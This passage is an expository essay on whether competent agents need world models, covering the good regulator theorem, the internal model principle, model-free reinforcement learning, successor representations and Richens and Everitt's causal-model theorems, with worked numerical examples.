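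Wentworth first replaces the regulator's direct view of the system with some data X, such as a set of thermometer readings, from which it could work out the system's state. The simplest optimal regulator then responds to the data only through the state. If two sets of readings both mean that the day is cold, it does the same thing for both. This comes closer to using a model, but it shows only that the regulator behaves as if it identified the weather before choosing an action, not that it actually does so.

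Next, the data may leave the state uncertain. Wentworth also replaces low entropy with high expected utility. If the data are x, the expected utility of an action r is

Σ P(s|x) u(r,s),

where the sum runs over the states s, and u(r,s) is the utility of taking action r in state s. The data enter this formula only through P(s|x), the regulator's belief state after seeing the data, also called the posterior distribution. Two sets of data with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator with no needless variation in its behaviour will solve it in the same way both times. (Wentworth isn't sure that this holds for entropy. There, the best response to one set of data can depend on what the regulator does after seeing others, as with the coin on cold days.) Even so, the regulator might go straight from data to action without ever representing the posterior.

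The last step closes off that possibility by separating the data from the decision in time. The regulator receives X and stores something about it in a memory M. Later it receives further data Y, which determine the task it faces, and it has to act on M and Y alone. Wentworth proves that M must correspond one-to-one with the posterior distribution if three further conditions hold:

- The regulator acts optimally.
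- Its memory holds as little information as optimal action allows.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two sets of data with different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task.

If two sets of data lead to different posteriors, then by the last condition there is a task in which they require different actions. The regulator has only its memory to tell the two cases apart, so it must store something different in each. If the two sets lead to the same posterior, both require the same action in any given task, so a memory that distinguished them would hold more information than necessary. The contents of the memory therefore differ exactly when the posteriors do. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal way to behave, but says that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

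The loose and stiff doors from the last section give an example. They are equally common and look alike, but loose doors open on 60% of pushes and stiff doors on 10%. A robot pushes its door twice, and a spring shuts the door whenever it opens. Later, the robot gets one attempt to leave, through either the door or a hatch. It doesn't learn whether the hatch opens 30% or 50% of the time until it has to choose.

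| Result of the two pushes | Probability that the door is loose | Chance that the next push works | Best choice, hatch at 30% | Best choice, hatch at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes | 0.16 | 0.18 | Hatch | Hatch |
| One success | 0.73 | 0.46 | Door | Hatch |
| Two successes | 0.97 | 0.59 | Door | Door |

The two pushes have four possible outcomes, because a single success can come first or second. The order doesn't affect the posterior, so the smallest adequate memory does not record it. That memory must still distinguish the three rows, because no two of them have the same best choices at both settings of the hatch. If the hatch always opened 30% of the time, the robot would need to remember only whether any push had succeeded, and if it always opened 70% of the time, the robot would not need to remember the pushes at all.

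Three coloured lights would serve as this memory, with red for no successes, amber for one and green for two, because Wentworth's theorem doesn't specify the encoding. The lights distinguish the posteriors without containing the numbers 0.16, 0.73 and 0.97, or the facts that loose doors open on 60% of pushes and stiff ones on 10%. Those facts affect how the robot responds to each light, but the theorem doesn't settle how, or whether, they are stored. Wentworth therefore shows that a belief state is necessary, but doesn't show that the robot needs a predictor of what its actions lead to.

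The conditions are also strict. A robot with plenty of storage could keep the full log of its pushes and still act optimally. One could compute the posterior from that log, but different logs can give the same posterior, so the two would not correspond one-to-one. The argument also no longer applies if we allow slightly imperfect behaviour. Suppose the hatch is equally likely to be at either setting, and the robot uses one fewer light by showing green after either one or two successes. Its best choice on green is then the door. This is a mistake only after a single success with the hatch at 50%, and it lowers the robot's overall chance of getting out by 0.6 percentage points.

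### Regulation that survives a change in the machinery

Control engineers found that a model is also necessary if regulation must stay perfect when the equipment changes. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed this idea, the internal model principle, in *The Internal Model Principle for Linear Multivariable Regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

Take the wine cellar during a long cold spell, this time with only a heater. Let e be the cellar's temperature minus 12°. In each hour half of the existing error disappears by itself, the weather takes away 3° and the heater adds u degrees:

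e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + u(t) − 3.

Without heating, the error settles at −6, which is the 6° in the table of outcomes. The obvious remedy is to heat in proportion to the shortfall. If the heater adds one degree for each degree of shortfall, the cellar settles at 2° too cold. It can't do better with this rule, because the heater works only while there is an error. A stronger response reduces the error, but a response strong enough to bring it down to 1.5° would make the temperature swing ever more widely.

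If the engineer knows all the numbers, she can set the heater to add 3° an hour and leave it. The error goes to zero, and the heater needs no thermometer. But if the heater later loses a tenth of its power, it will add only 2.7° an hour, and the cellar will settle 0.6° too cold.

Integral control avoids both problems. Each hour, the controller changes its setting by a tenth of the current error:

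u(t+1) = u(t) − 0.1 e(t).

If the controller starts with the heater off and the cellar at 6°, it brings the temperature to within 0.3° of the target after nine hours and keeps it there as the remaining error shrinks to zero. The setting can stop changing only when the error is exactly zero, which in the original cellar happens at a setting of 3. If the heater loses a tenth of its power, the setting climbs to 3.33 and the error returns to zero. The same would happen if the insulation got somewhat worse.

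The principle explains why this works. The weather's effect is unknown but constant, so it follows the rule that the next value equals the present one. When the error is zero, the controller's setting follows the same rule. Control theorists say that the controller contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. If the weather's effect rose and fell each day, the controller would need a component that could produce a 24-hour cycle of its own. Francis and Wonham show that a linear regulator that keeps working under small changes in its parameters must have feedback from the regulated quantity and such a copy inside the feedback loop. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* adds that the controller needs to copy only the parts of a signal that matter for driving the error to zero. It can ignore, for example, a gust of wind whose effect dies away by itself.

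Conant and Ashby called regulation by error a primitive method because it can't act until something has gone wrong. A cow's brain has a centre that raises heat production when its blood cools, but the cow normally responds to cold air on its skin before its blood temperature falls. They concluded that a regulator guided by errors could never be perfect. The integral controller makes errors at the start, but it eliminates them in the long run if the disturbance is constant, even though it never senses the weather.

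### The assumptions behind the principle

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version for systems in general, linear or not. He starts from four assumptions:

- **Internal stability.** Wherever the whole system starts, the state of the outside world eventually determines the states of the controller and of what it controls. In the cellar, the heater's setting always ends up at the level that the weather requires.
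- **Perfect regulation.** The error reaches zero and stays there.
- **Error feedback.** The outside world affects the controller only through the error. While the error is zero, the controller's next state therefore depends only on its present one.
- **Detectability.** Someone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the state of the outside world.

These imply that different states of the outside world go with different states of the controller. Suppose two states of the world went with the same controller state. While regulation is perfect, the controller runs on its own, so it would behave identically from then on in both cases. Watching the controller would then not reveal which of the two states the world had been in, which contradicts detectability. Since the controller's states also change in step with those of the outside world, Wonham describes the controller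 as containing a faithful copy of the world's dynamics.

Here error feedback is an assumption, but Wonham also argues that robustness makes it necessary. His argument requires regulation to stay perfect under a rich range of independent changes in the outside world and in the equipment. A single case isn't enough, because the heater with a fixed setting of 3 achieves zero error without feedback, though only at one exact heater strength.

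One complaint about *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, was that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The post's author replied that this was about right, and that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they are doing their job. One assumption, detectability, can be met by relabelling the states of the world. If the controller treats two states alike forever, we can count them as one, and the "model" then has to cover only the differences to which the controller responds.

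Thobani argues that things with no model can satisfy the conditions. One of his examples is a rock with a built-in clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions, on a shore where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, while a low one leaves it on the seabed. Someone who knows the rock's location and the number of waves since then can work out the height of the present wave. So we can group the rock's states to match the waves exactly, even though nothing in the rock predicts them. He concludes that matching states is not enough, and that a real model has to make predictions that something uses.

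The integral controller is a better candidate than the rock, because the cellar would cool if someone reset the controller's setting to zero. But it models very little. It copies how the disturbance behaves over time, but has no estimate of how strongly the heater warms the cellar or how quickly the cellar loses heat. Even the engineer needs only a rough idea of these, since the original cellar would have settled at 12° if the controller had corrected by any fraction of the error below a half. Unlike a world model, the controller contains nothing that could be used to predict the temperature after an arbitrary sequence of heater settings.

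Wentworth and the control theorists derive a model only from success under varied tasks or conditions. A robot that always faces the same hatch needs to remember one fact at most, and a heater that never loses power can stay at one setting. In Wentworth's theorem, varied tasks force the robot to keep what it has learned about the door, and limited memory forces it to discard the rest. In the internal model principle, the controller needs a model because it must handle changes that the designer could not allow for in advance.

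## The case that competence needs no model

The integral controller keeps a wine cellar at 12° without estimating how strongly its heater works, because the thermometer shows whether to heat more or less. Some researchers think much of intelligent behaviour works like this, using current information from the senses instead of a stored model. They can point to working robots and to a learning algorithm that provably finds an optimal policy without estimating a transition function.

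### Robots that look instead of remembering

A typical mobile robot of the early 1980s used its sensors to build a description of its surroundings, planned a route within that description and drove along it. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) instead describes robots built from layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete activity. The lowest layer steers the robot away from nearby objects. A second makes it wander by picking a new heading from time to time, and a third picks a distant spot and steers the robot toward it. The layers run in parallel, and a higher one can override a lower one. If someone steps in front of a robot on its way down a corridor, the lowest layer turns it aside without using a map or a plan. Brooks reports that a series of these robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

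Brooks's case against stored models is partly practical. A map of an office goes out of date when someone moves a chair, so a robot with a map still has to look where it is going, and may therefore not need the map. Brooks also thought that researchers who gave a robot a tidy description of the world had already done the hardest part of its work, deciding what matters in a messy scene.

But looking shows a robot only the current state of the world. A robot that gets a single attempt, at either the door or the hatch, can see that both are shut but not that the door opens on 35% of pushes. It could find that out by pushing many times, if it had the time and failures did no harm. A robot can easily look at the world instead of storing a record of its current state, but it can replace a predictor with trial and error only where trying an action takes little time or effort and the result can be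 undone.

Brooks claimed less than his slogan suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his reply to critics who thought he allowed no representation at all. He wrote that he had rejected the traditional schemes of artificial intelligence and explicit representations of goals, but that there could still be "representations which are partial models of the world".

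### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

A fielder can catch a high ball without predicting where it will land. Such a prediction would have to account for the ball's speed, angle and spin, and for the wind, and she has only a few seconds. Once the ball is on its way down, she can instead use a rule that psychologists call the gaze heuristic. She keeps her eyes on the ball and runs so that the angle at which she looks up at it stays the same.

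The rule works because the angle depends only on the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her. If the angle stays constant, the distance has to shrink in proportion to the height. At 45°, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away, and by the time it is 1 metre up it is 1 metre away. When the height reaches zero, so does the distance. This holds regardless of wind or spin. A gust changes how fast she has to run, but it also changes the angle, so she can correct for it.

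The fielder does need to know that running towards the ball raises the angle and backing away lowers it. This is a prediction, though a very coarse one, and the integral controller depends on a similar fact about its heater. Unlike a predictor, the rule gives her no landing point, so she can't use it to decide whether a teammate is better placed or to reach the ball if she loses it in the sun.

### Learning to act well by trial and error

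Brooks designed his robots' rules by hand. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, lets an agent find a good policy for itself. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When the estimates are correct, the agent can act optimally by taking the action with the highest estimate in its current state.

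The agent improves the estimates in three steps:

1. It takes an action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s'.
2. It computes a target, r + g max Q(s',a'), where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The target is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best it now expects from s'.
3. It moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards the target. The fraction of the distance that it moves is the step size, α.

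In one line, the new value is

Q(s,a) + α[r + g max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)].

With g = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the robot that has to leave a room through the door or the hatch might, partway through training, have estimates of 0.60 for pushing the door and 0.50 for walking to the hatch. If it pushes and the door stays shut, the reward is 0 and the best estimate where it stands is still 0.60, so the target is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The estimate for pushing falls to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.54 − 0.60) = 0.594. If the push works instead, the target is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.64.

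The robot doesn't record how often pushes work. The 0.35 probability of success still affects its estimates, because 35% of its pushes produce the higher target. Value iteration needs the transition function to compute an average over the possible next states. In Q-learning, the environment produces the outcomes in the right proportions, and many small updates average them.

In 1992, Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the transition probabilities must not change, the rewards must be bounded and g must be less than 1. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever. The step sizes for each state and action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets the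 estimates recover from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of chance die out. With α fixed at 0.1, the robot's estimates would keep jumping up and down with every push.

So an agent can reach an optimal policy without a transition function. However, *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that model-free methods need many interactions with the environment and have to relearn when its dynamics change. They also transfer poorly to new tasks. When delay began to matter more in the room, the robot with a model could recalculate without another push, while a Q-learner would have to go back to the door and practise.

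Q-learning doesn't avoid the problem with the clinic's records either. An agent that learned its values from the clerk's log would also withhold a treatment that works. It would learn the correct values, still without a model, if it chose the treatments itself without regard to how ill the patients were. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that observation alone is not always enough. It constructs a family of two-action environments in which every learner that only observes has nonzero worst-case regret, while a single informative experiment allows zero regret.

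### What a model could add

A more general argument against the need for a model is that, however an agent makes its decisions, the result is a policy, and another agent could follow the same policy without the reasoning behind it.

*On the Capability Separation* proves that any controller that first predicts a future and then chooses an action to go with it has a counterpart that behaves identically without making predictions. Suppose a robot, on seeing a green lamp, predicts an open door 80% of the time and a shut one 20% of the time. It pushes in 90% of the cases where it has predicted "open" and 10% of the cases where it has predicted "shut", so it pushes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second robot that predicts nothing and pushes 74% of the time on green behaves identically. The same calculation works for every possible history, so the result holds for every controller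 of this kind.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) argues that an agent's predictions can't support a better decision than the information used to compute them. When the lamp is green, the latch is free with probability 0.83. If a robot sees only the green lamp, its predictions of whether the next push will work can't be more than 83% accurate, however detailed its simulation of the latch.

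These results show that a model isn't logically necessary, but they don't account for the memory and experience an agent would need without one. The theorem in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares decision rules that use the same information, not networks of the same size. An agent with two actions and two possible observations at each step could have any of about a billion billion histories after thirty steps. A table with an entry for each history would reproduce any planner's behaviour, but nobody could store it or gather the experience to fill it in. A model may be the only practical way to get the same behaviour.

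Richens and colleagues argue that general agents need models, but they grant that model-free agents have largely supported Brooks's view by handling a wide range of tasks. They add that some of these agents may have learned implicit models, and that researchers have found signs of planning inside them.

### How little an optimal policy reveals

Suppose the Q-learner has finished training, and we see it walk from the door to the hatch and keep trying the hatch until it gets out. If a push opens the door with probability p, pushing until it opens has a value of p/(0.1 + 0.9p). Walking to the hatch has a value of 0.878, which is higher for every p below about 0.42. The robot's policy is therefore optimal whether the door opens on 35% of pushes, 5% or none, so we cannot infer from the policy which of these is true.

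We can measure this in bits. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If we knew how the hatch worked and considered every p from 0 to 1 equally likely, the robot's choice would give us 0.98 bits about p. A full description of p would take infinitely many bits, since p can be any number in that range.

Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair prove a general result of this kind in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their environments have n states with m actions in each, and their observer initially considers all transition functions equally likely. The agent sees the state and follows a fixed rule that names one action per state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer then learns which of them is optimal for some reward. The proof has three parts:

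- **Almost every environment has a single optimal policy.** The difference in value between two policies varies smoothly with the transition probabilities. The proof shows that it isn't zero everywhere, and a function of this type can then be zero only on a set of environments with no volume. Ties between policies are therefore negligibly rare.
- **Every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments.** Take an environment where the best action at a shut door is to push, and exchange the effects of pushing and waiting there. Waiting is now best. This exchange pairs each environment that favours one policy with an environment that favours the other, and it preserves volume.
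- **Learning the policy leaves a fraction 1/mⁿ of the possibilities.** The observer gains log₂(mⁿ) bits, which equals n log₂ m.

The reward can be any non-constant function of the state, and the agent can maximise its discounted sum, its total over a limited time or its long-run average. The observer's prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged.

For 100 states and four actions, the formula gives 200 bits. The transition function has 39,600 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies about one bit for every 198 of them. No deterministic policy without memory could supply more, because there are only 4¹⁰⁰ such policies. Harwood and colleagues describe the figure as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires. But an agent could hold those 200 bits without being able to predict the result of a single action.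 The robot's choice of the hatch, for example, shows only that p is between 0 and 0.42. The theorem covers only deterministic, memoryless policies that are exactly optimal, in environments where the agent sees the whole state. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much an imperfect policy reveals.

### Action values hold more than the policy does

However, the Q-learner also keeps the action values from which it derives its policy, and these can be far more informative than the policy alone.

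The simplest case is the goal of being in a particular state s' at the next step. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it arrives there and 0 otherwise, and later steps don't count. The expected reward for taking action a in state s is then the probability of arriving, so Q(s,a) = P(s'|s,a). With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each update leaves Q equal to the fraction of attempts that have succeeded so far, which is the number a model-based learner would get by counting. An agent that learned action values for every goal of this sort would have learned the whole transition function, even though its training was entirely model-free. Its policy would contain much less of this information, because it depends only on which action has the highest value. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour on such immediate goals puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

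With longer goals, the transition probabilities are still in the values but take some algebra to extract. Return to the robot in the room, whose value for pushing the door is 0.8637. Suppose we know that a push either gets the robot out, which is worth 1, or leaves it at the door, which is worth 0.9 × 0.878 = 0.7902 after the discount. Then

0.8637 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7902,

and p = 0.0735/0.2098 = 0.35. From the robot's policy, we could tell only that p was below 0.42.

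One equation was enough because there was only one unknown. Suppose a push might also send the robot sliding to the hatch, a position worth 0.9 × 0.976 = 0.878 after the discount. The same value of 0.8637 would then fit both a robot that gets out on 35% of pushes and never slides, and one that gets out on 27% and slides on 20%. To tell these two cases apart, we need the action values for a second goal, such as reaching the hatch.

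The general method works as follows. Let the possible next states be s₁ to sₙ. For goal i, let wᵢ(s') be the value of landing in s', which is the reward for arriving there plus g times the highest action value in s'. We can compute it from the goal and the agent's own action values. The value of taking action a in state s is the average of these landing values, weighted by the transition probabilities:

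Qᵢ(s,a) = P(s₁|s,a) wᵢ(s₁) + … + P(sₙ|s,a) wᵢ(sₙ).

For a given state and action, every quantity here is known except the n probabilities, and these are the same for every goal. Each goal therefore gives one linear equation in the same unknowns. If we write the landing values as a matrix W with one row per goal, the probabilities as a column p and the action values as a column q, the equations become

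Wp = q.

If n goals have linearly independent rows, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then W has an inverse and p = W⁻¹q. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which gives one more equation, so n − 1 goals are enough if their rows and a row of ones are linearly independent. We can reuse W for every other state and action, changing only q. For the immediate goals above, each row of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so p equals q.

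Another goal helps recover the model only if its values for the next states add information that the other goals don't provide. "Get out" and "get out for twice the reward" give proportional values, so the second adds nothing. Larger environments also require more goals. An agent with 100 states needs 99 suitable goals, and the action values for a single goal supply only one of the equations required for each state and action. A specialist could therefore be competent without having a recoverable model.

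The method is also sensitive to errors, so an agent's values can be accurate enough for good decisions but too rough to yield a model. If the robot's value for pushing were wrong by 0.01, the robot would still walk to the hatch, but the p we computed would be off by about 0.05. With g = 0.99, the same error would change p by about 0.45, because the agent would value getting out later almost as much as getting out now.

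### Storing where one will end up

Between a table of action values and a full transition function, there is a third thing an agent can store. The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table M of the visits that an agent expects to make to each state, given where it starts and the policy it follows. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do. The value of a state is then the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward:

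V(s) = Σ M(s,s') R(s').

Suppose a robot knows two routes through a building. One goes from A through C to E, where the robot finds 10 coins, and the other goes from B through D to F, where it finds 1. With g = 0.9, the robot's row for A has 1 visit to A, 0.9 to C and 0.81 to E. Starting at A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and starting at B is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

If someone swaps the coins, the robot only has to learn the new amounts at E and F. It multiplies them by its stored visits and prefers B without another trip from either start. A Q-learner would keep preferring A until it had repeated the routes. But suppose someone instead rebuilds the corridors so that C leads to F and D leads to E. If the robot then practises only from C and D, its rows for A and B still contain the old destinations, and it wrongly keeps choosing A.

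An agent can learn M with updates like those of Q-learning, using visits in place of rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look like planning with a model may therefore come from mechanisms much like those of model-free learning.

Whether M is itself a model depends on which sense of the word we use. *Reward Bases* writes it as the series

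M = I + gT + g²T² + …,

where T contains the transition probabilities under the agent's present policy and I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit to the starting state. Every term after the first is gT times the one before, so M = I + gTM. Solving for T gives T = (I − M⁻¹)/g. Anyone with M and g can therefore recover where the agent's own behaviour leads from each state. They can't recover what would follow from an action that the agent never takes. M thus contains a model of the environment under one policy, but not a world model.

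### How people adapt to changed rewards and changed routes

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people store predictions of this kind. In their first experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. At the start of each game, they watched two sequences of three images, one sequence leading to a larger reward than the other, and rated which starting image was better. Next, they saw the sequences only from the middle images onward. In some games the rewards at the ends had been swapped, in others the middle images now led to each other's endings, and in the rest nothing had changed. Finally, they rated the starting images again, without having seen them since the change.

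After either change, the start that was worse becomes the better one. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports that researchers traditionally took success at handling either change as a sign of model-based learning. The three kinds of learner should still behave differently.

| What the learner stores | After the rewards change places | After the transitions change places |
|---|---|---|
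| Action values | Keeps its old preference | Keeps its old preference |
| Successor representation | Reverses its preference | Keeps its old preference |
| One-step model | Reverses its preference | Reverses its preference |

The participants matched none of the three rows. They shifted their preferences after both changes, but more after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). This difference was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations across participants. The shift after changed transitions was still about 1.2 standard deviations larger than in games without a change (t(57) = 9.05). People also took longer to respond when the transitions had changed. In a second experiment, where participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, Momennejad and colleagues again found that people coped better with changed rewards than with changed transitions.

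Someone who plans with a full model could show the same pattern by learning new rewards faster than new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner as a rival explanation, with a step size of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. But in the middle phase of the first experiment, participants did not learn the changed rewards any sooner than the changed transitions, which counts against this explanation.

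Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine a successor representation with planning from a one-step model. The successor representation would explain why people adapted more fully to new rewards than to new transitions. It can't explain why they adapted to new transitions at all, since they never saw the starting images lead to the new endings. They had to combine what they remembered about the first step with what they had just learned about the second.

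## The case that adapting to changed conditions requires a causal model

In the experiments of Momennejad and colleagues, people saw part of what had changed before they had to choose again. Sometimes an agent gets only a description of the change, such as that an electrician has wired a lamp to stay green, and has to act well without practice. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can do this for a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned, and they show how an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

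### Bets on a lamp

A machine has two lamps, X and Y. In each round, an agent bets on whether Y will be lit or dark, and wins 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Y lights up in 30% of rounds, so the agent should bet on "dark", which wins 70% of the time.

A technician then starts forcing Y to light up in a randomly chosen fraction q of the rounds. She tells the agent q, but not which rounds she has picked. Y is now lit with probability q + 0.3(1 − q), and the agent should switch its bet to "lit" once this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q is above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

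Now suppose an observer doesn't know how often Y lights up when nobody interferes. She can ask the technician to try different values of q and note where the agent switches. If the unknown probability is p, the switch comes when q + p(1 − q) = 0.5, so

p = 1 − 0.5/(1 − q).

A switch at 0.286 gives p = 0.3. This is much like finding the door's probability by varying the hatch, except that here the technician varies the environment instead of the agent's options.

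The same method can show which lamp drives the other. X lights up in 40% of rounds. Y lights up in 45% of the rounds when X is lit and 20% of the rounds when X is dark, which makes 30% of rounds overall. These figures fit a machine in which X drives Y, but they fit equally well if Y drives X, with X lighting up 60% of the time when Y is lit and 31% of the time when Y is dark. Each combination of lit and dark lamps is as frequent in one machine as in the other, so telling the machines apart takes more than watching the lamps. It can be done from the agent's bets if the technician also holds X on or off.

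| What the technician does to X | Agent switches at, if X drives Y | Agent switches at, if Y drives X |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Holds it on | 0.091 | 0.286 |
| Holds it off | 0.375 | 0.286 |

If X drives Y, holding X on raises Y's probability to 0.45, and the agent switches after only a little more forcing, at 0.05/0.55 = 0.091. If Y drives X, nothing the technician does to X affects Y.

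When X drives Y, the observer can also work out how often X lights up. She knows from the switch points that Y's probability is 0.45 with X on, 0.20 with X off and 0.30 with X left alone, so X is lit with probability (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.45 − 0.20) = 0.4. She now has the complete causal model, without having looked at either lamp.

When Y drives X, an agent that can't see X has no reason to take it into account, so the observer can learn nothing more about X from the agent's bets. If the agent sees X before betting, it can use X as evidence about Y, and the observer can measure how strong that evidence is. She has the technician turn both lamps on in a fraction q of rounds, and in the rest hold Y off and leave X alone. When the agent sees X lit, the odds that Y is also lit are q to 0.314(1 − q), where 0.314 is the chance that X lights up while Y is dark. The agent switches its bet when these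 odds are even, at q = 0.239, so the observer can recover that chance by calculating 0.239/0.761 = 0.314.

### The two theorems

Richens and Everitt describe such problems with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal model that also contains a decision and a utility. By convention, a square stands for the decision, circles for the environment's variables and a diamond for the utility. The utility is a function of its direct causes. In the betting problem, where X causes Y, the arrows are X → Y → utility and bet → utility. If the agent sees X, a dashed arrow runs from X to the bet. The model gives probabilities for everything except the decision, which the agent's policy determines.

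They consider domain shifts built from local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that depends on no other variable. Examples are holding a lamp on, reversing it so that it is dark whenever it would have been lit, and adding 5 to a numerical variable. This restriction avoids assuming the graph that the observer wants to find. For instance, a technician can't make Y copy X if Y already drives X, because that would create a loop. A mixture of local interventions is a random choice among several, with stated probabilities, like the choice the technician makes with q.

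The agent receives a description of the shift and responds with a policy. The theorems also require several things of the task:

- The decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that affects the utility. The agent's bet doesn't change the lamps.
- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment's variables. If a bet on "lit" won whatever Y did, the agent could always make that bet, and the observer would learn nothing. Richens and Everitt call this condition domain dependence.
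- The set of variables is causally sufficient, with no common cause left out, although the agent need not see them all.
- The observer knows what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

By Theorem 1, an optimal agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables that matter only because they inform the agent, since they affect the utility through its decision. The theorem holds for almost all causal influence diagrams that meet these conditions.

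"Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. If these numbers were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero. One exception is a task where a variable changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and only the average of Y affects the expected utility. The agent could then ignore that variable without loss.

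Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If the agent's absolute regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack the arrows for some weak causes.

A good causal model is also enough to find a good policy after any of these shifts, so Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt and learning a causal model are equivalent. They present their result as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem. It does rule out the regulator that pumps well water whatever the weather, because domain dependence excludes tasks where one fixed response is always best.

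### How the proof works

An account of the paper on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To keep the utility high under every disturbance, an agent has to take account of how the utility's direct causes affect it, then of what affects those causes, and so on back through the graph. The proof turns this into a procedure for the observer:

1. Choose a shift to study and see what the agent decides.
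2. Find a setting of all the variables for which another decision would be better. The observer can work this out from the utility function, and domain dependence guarantees that such a setting exists.
3. Impose that setting with probability q, and the shift under study otherwise. Find the value of q at which the agent changes its decision.
4. Use this value to calculate how much the two decisions differ in expected utility under the shift under study.

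Let Δ be the advantage of the new decision under the imposed setting, which the observer knows. Let Q be its advantage under the shift under study, which is unknown and negative. The agent switches when the mixture makes the two decisions equally good, at qΔ + (1 − q)Q = 0. So

Q = −qΔ/(1 − q).

For lamp Y, Δ is 1 and q is 0.286, which gives Q = −0.4. This is the 0.3 chance of winning on "lit" minus the 0.7 chance of winning on "dark".

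In a larger environment, Q would usually depend on many unknown probabilities. The observer therefore starts with a variable that directly affects the utility and has the technician hold every other variable fixed. If the free variable has more than two possible values, the technician also merges all but one of them into a single value. Q then contains only one unknown probability, which the observer can solve for. She repeats this with the other variables held at different values to find out which of them change the probability. These are the free variable's direct causes. She then does the same for each of those causes. The formula for Q now contains a chain of probabilities from the cause to the utility, but she already knows all of them except the one she is solving for.

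This result is surprising because all the evidence comes from a single decision. Methods for discovering causes usually measure the responses of many variables to an intervention. Here the observer can recover causal relations between variables that neither she nor the agent can see, by observing only what the agent does.

### Agents that make mistakes

Near the switch point, the two bets are almost equally good, so an agent with a small regret can change its bet too early or too late. When the technician forces Y on with probability q, a bet on "lit" is better than a bet on "dark" by 1.4q − 0.4. This difference is between −0.05 and 0.05 when q is between 0.25 and 0.321, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere in that range. The observer would estimate Y's probability at 0.333 if the agent switched at 0.25, and at 0.263 if it switched at 0.321. Her estimate of 0.3 can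 therefore be off by about 0.035 in either direction. Halving the agent's regret would roughly halve the error.

The agent's mistakes also make the graph harder to recover. If X drives Y, the observer estimates Y's probability at about 0.45 with X on and 0.20 with X off. With a regret of 0.05, each estimate is off by at most about 0.04, so she can be sure that X affects Y. But if the true probabilities were 0.32 and 0.28, the agent's mistakes could explain the whole difference. Richens and Everitt leave the arrow out in such cases, so their procedure can miss weak causes but never adds false ones.

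They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, an arrow between them in a random direction, random probabilities, and a random utility for each combination of the variables' values and a binary decision. The simulated agent computed the better decision, but chose at random between the two whenever the worse one fell within the allowed regret.

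Richens and Everitt express this regret as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When they allowed 30% regret, the procedure still found the arrow's correct direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors in the estimated probabilities appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

This is an easy test in one respect, because an agent that chooses at random near the switch point is as likely to switch early as late, so its mistakes partly cancel out over many trials. An agent that always switched late would mislead the observer more, and Theorem 2 must also cover such agents. The simulation also had only two variables and no trained agents.

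Richens and Everitt suggest a practical use for such a procedure. Suppose two diseases affect how well a painkiller works, and doctors can cure each disease but have no test for either. An observer could learn whether one disease causes the other by curing the first and seeing how doctors change their use of the painkiller.

### What a record of the past can't supply

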